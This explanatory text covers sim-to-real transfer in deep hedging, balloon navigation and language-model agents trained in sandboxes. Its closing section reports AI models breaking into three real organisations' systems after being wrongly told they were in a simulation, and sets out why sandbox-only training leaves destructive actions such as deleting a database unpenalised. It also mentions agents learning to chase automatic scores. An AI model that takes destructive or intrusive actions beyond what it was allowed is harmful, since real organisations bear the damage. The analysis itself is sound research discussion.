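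A market that keeps drifting eventually leaves the training range. Schneider, Looser and colleagues simulated this in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) with eight consecutive blocks of prices from the Heston model, whose average return and long-run variance changed steadily from block to block. They trained the networks on the first five blocks, used the sixth to choose settings and tested on the last two.

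Their method, WRAP, lets an adversary make two changes to the training data. It can shift the prices within each path, up to a budget $\varepsilon$, and give more weight to paths with high losses, up to a budget $\tau$. For small budgets, the worst average loss is approximately

$$\bar L + \varepsilon\,\Upsilon + c\sqrt{\tau}\,\sigma$$

Here $\bar L$ is the ordinary average loss, $\Upsilon$ measures how sensitive the loss is to small price changes, $\sigma$ is the spread of losses across paths, and $c$ is a constant that depends on how we measure the change in weights. If two equally likely paths have losses of 1 and 3, then $\bar L = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$. With a squared measure of the change, $c = 1$, and a budget of $\tau = 0.04$ lets the adversary move the weights from 0.5 each to 0.4 and 0.6. The average loss rises to 2.2, as the formula predicts. Training against this adversary therefore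 favours hedges whose losses are similar across paths.

The table gives the average loss in the worst outcomes, over five training runs. "Recent" means newer training blocks had more weight from the start.

| Training | Sixth block | Seventh block | Eighth block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, equal weights | 6.87 | 7.95 | 8.99 |
| Ordinary, recent | 6.65 | 7.74 | 8.71 |
| WRAP, equal weights | 6.01 | 6.64 | 7.27 |
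| WRAP, recent | 5.95 | 6.60 | 7.22 |

WRAP reduced the loss in the eighth block by about a fifth and barely worsened the average result, which was −4.58 instead of −4.53. But its loss still rose by 21% between the sixth block and the eighth, compared with 31% for ordinary training.

The parameters in this experiment drifted between paths but stayed fixed during the life of each option. A separate test based on five real shares used two training schemes, one of which redrew the market's parameters at every trading step. Across both schemes, WRAP had a lower risk than ordinary training in six of ten cases and the same risk in three. Schneider and colleagues fitted the simulated test market to prices from 2024 and 2025. It was calmer than the training period, so there was less for the extra robustness to protect against.

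### Balloons in uncertain winds

Loon, a company that provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere, used reinforcement learning to keep them in place. A balloon could only control its altitude, so it steered by finding an altitude where the wind blew the right way. It measured the wind only where it was, and the forecasts for other places and altitudes were often wrong.

Bellemare, Candido and colleagues trained a balloon controller in simulation (*Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, 2020). According to Axios, they added random noise to wind data so that the controller would encounter a range of possible winds (*A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere*, 2020). Candido reports that it learned from tens of millions of simulated flight hours (*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).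 In a 39-day test over the Pacific, totaling nearly 3,000 flight hours, the controller kept balloons within 50 km of a target more often than Loon's previous controller did, and used less power.

This was an early success for transfer to a real machine whose conditions change during use, but the range of conditions was limited. In Cosmos' *AI makes its mark in the stratosphere*, atmospheric physicist Scott Osprey notes that winds above the equator persist for months at a time and that the controller might struggle elsewhere. Schuler and Kiselev (2025), in *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later examined controllers across months with very different winds. They score each forecast by the diversity of its winds, since a balloon cannot steer back if only one wind direction is available.

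Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, compared Loon's controller with one that adapts by replanning in flight:

1. The planner simulates possible sequences of climbs and descents, using the forecast and a model of the balloon.
2. It improves the best sequence by gradient descent and carries out the first few steps.
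3. It then plans again from the balloon's new position. In some versions, it also compares the winds it has measured with the forecast and corrects the forecast nearby.

In simulation, the planner kept the balloon within 50 km for up to 24% longer, or 1.8 extra hours per day, which implies an increase from about 7.5 to 9.3 hours. This comparison does not isolate the value of adapting, because the planner also looks ahead with an explicit model and uses more computing power in flight. The simulated forecast errors were artificial noise and did not include a sudden switch between wind regimes. Still, the result shows that a learned policy can outperform older controllers without being the best way to handle changing conditions.

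### Detecting unfamiliar conditions and falling back

An agent's belief only compares the conditions the agent knows, so the belief alone can't show that conditions are unfamiliar. Suppose the robot knows only dry floors and ice, and walks onto a wet floor, where the sensor reads "grip" 60% of the time. It gets 60 "grip" readings out of 100. If the floor cannot change, the odds of a dry floor over ice are $4^{60-40} = 4^{20}$, or about a trillion to 1. But 60 is five standard deviations below the 80 expected on a dry floor. To notice this, the agent also has to check how well its best explanation predicts the readings.

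Such a check takes time and has the same trade-off as the switching example, because a sensitive threshold causes more false alarms and a strict one delays detection. The check can also miss a new condition that produces familiar readings until it causes harm. For example, a load too heavy for a robot's joints may look normal while the robot stands still.

After an alarm, the agent can hand over to a simpler controller. In the driving example, driving slowly is a good fallback because it earns 0.2 on any road. Other tasks have no safe default. A bank that stops trading after selling an option is still exposed to the whole payoff, and a balloon that stops steering drifts away.

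Loon added a safety layer around its learned network, but Candido does not report how often the layer intervened or what it prevented. The success of the flights is therefore evidence for the network and the layer together. The simulator that Pasetsky and colleagues used includes one simple safety rule. If the battery falls below 2.5% of its capacity, the balloon may not pump in air to descend until the charge is back above 5%. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the rule from switching on and off repeatedly. The rule works without having to detect unfamiliar winds, but it protects only against the one danger its designers foresaw.

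The agent can also adapt to real data if it can collect enough before the harm occurs, and it needs less data when it has fewer parameters to adjust. *Towards a fast and robust deep hedging approach* (2025) trains one network on many markets and describes each market with a short list of parameters, so only that list has to change for a new market. With 1,000 simulated paths, this network and a conventional one both came close to the standard theoretical hedge, but with fewer paths the adaptable network did better on new data.

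Giving recent data more weight is simpler still, but it helped little in Schneider and colleagues' drifting market. It lowered the loss in the eighth block by 3% with ordinary training and by less than 1% with WRAP, which is well within the variation between training runs. Recent data resemble the next block more than old data do, but they still come from before the change.

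## Do the same problems arise for language-model agents trained in simulated environments?

Developers also use simulators to train agents that act through software instead of motors. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, can book flights, browse websites or serve customers by calling *tools*. Tools are programs that the model runs by writing their names and inputs. To improve such an agent by reinforcement learning, developers let it practise in a sandbox, an isolated set of programs and databases, and reward it for completing tasks. Another language model often plays the customer.

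*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats tool use as a POMDP, and *Agent-World* (2026) gives a similar definition for agents that also hold conversations. The table compares such an agent with a walking robot.

| Element | Walking robot | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Exact motion, condition of the motors, type of floor | What the customer wants, the contents of the database, whether each service is running |
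| Observation | Sensor readings | The customer's messages, tool descriptions and tool outputs |
| Action | Motor commands | A tool call or a message |
| Hidden parameters | Friction, mass, delay | The customer's patience, a tool's undocumented rules, how often services fail |

An agent's history is the transcript of messages, tool calls and outputs, which the model reads before every action. In a long task, the transcript can exceed the amount of text the model can process at once, so developers cut off the oldest part or replace it with a summary. This can bring back the problem of the memoryless learner. Suppose a customer says at the start that she can't fly on Fridays, and the summary leaves this out. The summary is then the same for customers with and without the restriction, so the agent can only do what works best on average. If 10% of customers in training have the restriction, booking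 a cheap Friday flight appears correct in 90% of cases.

### Four ways in which a simulator can differ from deployment

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that researchers who study unreliable language-model agents are rediscovering a problem already known in robotics. They sort the differences between benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and deployment by four elements of an MDP: observation, action, transition and reward. They measure the gap as a policy's score in simulation minus its score in reality, so an agent that fails every task in both has a gap of zero. The theorems on transfer instead compare the policy with the best achievable one in reality.

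Their paper proposes a research agenda and reports no new experiments. Its only numbers concern the observation gap and come from a study by Luo and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the paper. When a user writes in Chinese, an agent may choose the right tool but fill in a city's name in Chinese where the program accepts only English. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%.

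A likely reason is that "copy the user's word" and "write the word in English" lead to the same action when every user writes in English. Both rules then earn the same training reward, as with the mouse that could look for cheese or head for the corner. Training on examples where the two rules lead to different actions should therefore help. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) found that supervised training on correct tool calls substantially reduced these errors, and that reinforcement learning added only modest gains.

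For the other three elements, Liu, Chen and colleagues describe failures and cite other work:

- **Action:** Tools in training have distinct names and purposes. In deployment, two tools may share a name or do nearly the same thing, and the agent picks the wrong one.
- **Transition:** Simulated tools respond at once and without errors, while real ones time out or return incomplete data.
- **Reward:** Training rewards only the correct result, so the agent learns to ignore fees and waiting times that matter to its users.

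The paper calls the reward gap the most damaging in one passage and the transition gap often the most severe in another, but it gives no measurement that compares them. The reward gap is also harder to measure because, as *Sim2Signal* (2026) explains, a different reward changes the metric itself. *Sim2Signal*, which applies the same four elements to traffic lights, therefore compares the policy with one trained directly on the deployment objective.

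An unrealistic transition can teach an agent a harmful habit. In an example with invented numbers, an agent tries to book a flight and is told only that the tool timed out. With probability $q$, the booking went through anyway. One booking earns a reward of 1, no booking earns 0, and a double booking earns −1. The agent can stop, try again, or look up the customer's bookings before deciding, which reduces its reward by 0.05.

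| Response to the timeout | Expected reward | In training, $q = 0$ | In deployment, $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | $q$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Try again | $1 - 2q$ | 1 | 0 |
| Look up, then try again if needed | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If timed-out bookings never go through in the simulator, the agent learns to retry without checking whether the booking exists. Checking first is the best response once $q$, the fraction of timed-out bookings that do go through, exceeds 2.5%, so the simulator would not need to match the real fraction closely.

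### Measuring the gaps and training against them

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues tested all four kinds of change. They took 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways, most of them based on failures that software developers had reported. They then tested 21 models on the resulting 3,522 tasks. They also trained a model with 3 billion weights using domain randomisation, keeping an existing reinforcement-learning method but replacing its roughly 4,000 unaltered training examples with altered ones. The altered examples included changes to observations, actions and rewards, but not transitions.

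The table compares the result with those of the same model after ordinary training and of OpenAI's o4-mini. The first row gives success rates, and the other rows give the loss in percentage points.

| Change | Example | Ordinary training | Randomised training | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.8% | 64.3% | 70.9% |
| Observation | Typing errors in the request | 2.0 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Action | A second tool with the same name | 14.3 | 14.7 | 15.7 |
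| Reward | Misleading tool names and descriptions | 45.0 | 33.1 | 32.6 |
| Transition | The first tool call returns an error | 31.5 | 23.1 | 27.6 |

The ranking of the four gaps depends partly on how researchers sort the changes. The "reward" changes here alter the text about a tool's cost or speed but not which tool is correct, so strictly speaking they change the observation. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) sorts the changes differently and finds that altered tool outputs and observations do the most harm. Typing errors and paraphrases cause small losses, but changing the language caused a larger one in *SEATauBench* (2026), where average success fell from 0.68 to 0.55 when tool descriptions used five languages instead of only English.

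Randomised training reduced the performance loss from failed tool calls by 8.4 points, although the model never encountered such failures in training. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues attribute this to greater persistence, and the error counts support this explanation. When the first call failed, the model went on to fail 702 tasks with randomised training, compared with 808 without it. It gave up without another call in about 240 of these failures, down from 380, and made a wrong call in about 462, up from 428.

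But persistence cannot do harm in this benchmark, because a correct second call always earns full credit. In the booking example, the same habit causes double bookings. Each task also lasts only one turn, and the reported uncertainty accounts for the choice of tasks but not for variation between training runs.

### Simulated customers and real people

τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain all the required information.

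*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer, using the same tasks and the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

The simulated customers were more cooperative than people. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0%. Simulated customers also tended to give more details at once and to complain less when the agent made a mistake. An agent trained with them would get little practice in asking for missing details. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested a finished agent, so they did not measure how much training with simulated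 customers would harm an agent. Their human participants were also playing roles, so real customers may behave differently.

The participants often disagreed with the automatic score. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and failed or only partly complete in 33% of those that scored 1. Part of this disagreement may come from errors that later audits found in τ-bench. If developers use such a score as the training reward, the agent learns to get a high score even where customers would judge the result differently.

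Making simulated customers more realistic can be difficult. In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote instructions for one simulator based on what they had learned about people. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

### Does a greater variety of environments help?

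Training in a single environment can make a language-model agent worse in others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used four text environments: an online shop, the puzzle Sokoban, household chores and a science laboratory. A model was trained by reinforcement learning in one and tested in the other three. When the model had already had some supervised training, its success rate rose by 20 to 61 percentage points in the training environment but fell in the unseen environments, in all 12 combinations of training and test environment.

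Training on household chores reduced success in the laboratory from 18.0% to 10.0%, although the two involve similar tasks. Training on the puzzle game Sokoban reduced it only to 13.0%, so realism does not explain which environment did the least harm. Liu, Guan and colleagues suggest that agents transfer better from environments that require long plans and a lot of reading, but acknowledge that four environments are too few to settle this.

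They then tested the effect of text directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to about half of the training episodes. After training in the shop, this raised average success in the three unseen environments from 13.3% to 17.7%, compared with 18.0% before reinforcement learning. The extra details also helped after training on Sokoban or household chores, but the average never exceeded its starting level, so the method only prevented some of the damage from training.

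Agents have scored higher when trained in more environments. *Agent-World* built 1,978 environments, with 19,822 tools, from databases that a search agent collected on the web. The average score on parts of three outside benchmarks rose with the number of training environments.

*EnvFactory* (2026) compares 50, 75 and 85 environments and reports diminishing returns, because going from 75 to 85 helped less than going from 50 to 75. But the second increase added only 10 environments, while the first added 25, so the smaller gain does not by itself show that each new environment helped less.

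Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, separated the effect of variety from the effect of the amount of data. They generated 64 simulated apps, each with its own set of tools, and trained 849 models on different selections of tasks. The models learned by copying a stronger model's successful transcripts, not by reinforcement learning. Concentrating on 8 apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks, while spreading the tasks over all 64 apps worked best from 4,096 tasks on.

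They also compared two ways to use 32,768 tasks. One had 32 apps with 1,024 tasks each. The other had 64 apps with 128 tasks each, and repeated every task with four databases that contained more irrelevant data. The table shows success on the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark with unfamiliar apps.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Before training | Fewer apps, more tasks | More apps and databases |
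|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.7% | 38.4% | 45.0% |
| 9 | 26.4% | 53.0% | 56.2% |
| 27 | 61.5% | 73.8% | 74.1% |

Variety helped the smallest model most and made almost no difference to the largest, though it raised the largest model's scores by about 2 points on two other outside benchmarks. None of these tasks involved a simulated user, so the results don't show how much it would help to vary the users.

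### Where the comparison with robotics breaks down

A robot's developer can list the masses, frictions and delays that matter and choose a range for each, but no comparable list exists for what a customer might write or how a tool might behave. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues' 22 changes cover only kinds of failure that somebody had already documented. The theorems on continuous parameters also depend on the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality, and it is unclear how to measure that closeness for conversations.

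A second difference is pretraining. A robot's policy usually starts with random weights, so what it learns comes from the simulator. A language model has already learned about booking websites and error messages from text, and further training modifies what it learned. What it learned from text can be more useful than what it learns in the simulator. On ASTRA-Bench, another benchmark in Szot and colleagues' study, the 27-billion-weight model succeeded in 80.2% of tasks before further training and 79.3% after training on the more varied set of 32,768 tasks. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning in reasoning tasks mainly draws out knowledge the model already has, and reports little transfer in areas that are rare in pretraining, such as abstract logic.

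Larger models are not reliably less sensitive to altered conditions. In one family that Zhou, Yuan and colleagues tested, misleading tool information lowered the success rate by 42.9 points at 8 billion weights and by 50.9 points at 32 billion. The larger model still succeeded slightly more often across all altered tasks, 50.8% against 47.6%, because its success rate on unaltered tasks was higher.

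The simulator can also be a language model. *Agent-World* warns that such simulators invent facts and behave differently from real systems. They can still be useful for training. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained models on tools emulated by language models and reported gains on several benchmarks, including some with real programs.

Errors that the simulator and the agent share are harder to find. For example, a language model that emulates a hotel search may accept a city name in Chinese because it understands the word, while the real program rejects it. The agent would then earn a reward for the mistake that Luo and colleagues measured. Using several language models as simulators might not help, because most of the general-purpose models that played customers made the agent's task too easy.

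### Is the environment real?

Whether the environment is real can be a hidden parameter. Suppose deleting a database gives a reward of 1 in a sandbox and −99 in reality. Deleting it is worthwhile only if the probability that the environment is real is below 1%. But if all training takes place in sandboxes, deletion always gives a reward of 1, so training doesn't reward the agent for checking whether an environment is real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they largely treated the systems as part of the exercise.

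Developers could add sandboxes that look real and penalise harmful actions there. If the agent can still tell these sandboxes from reality, the general rule about training weights gives no guarantee, because the agent has never trained in an environment that it recognises as real. Forbidding the harmful action in both sandboxes and reality would remove the need to tell them apart, but it would also prevent exercises that require the action, such as tests of how well an agent can break into a computer.
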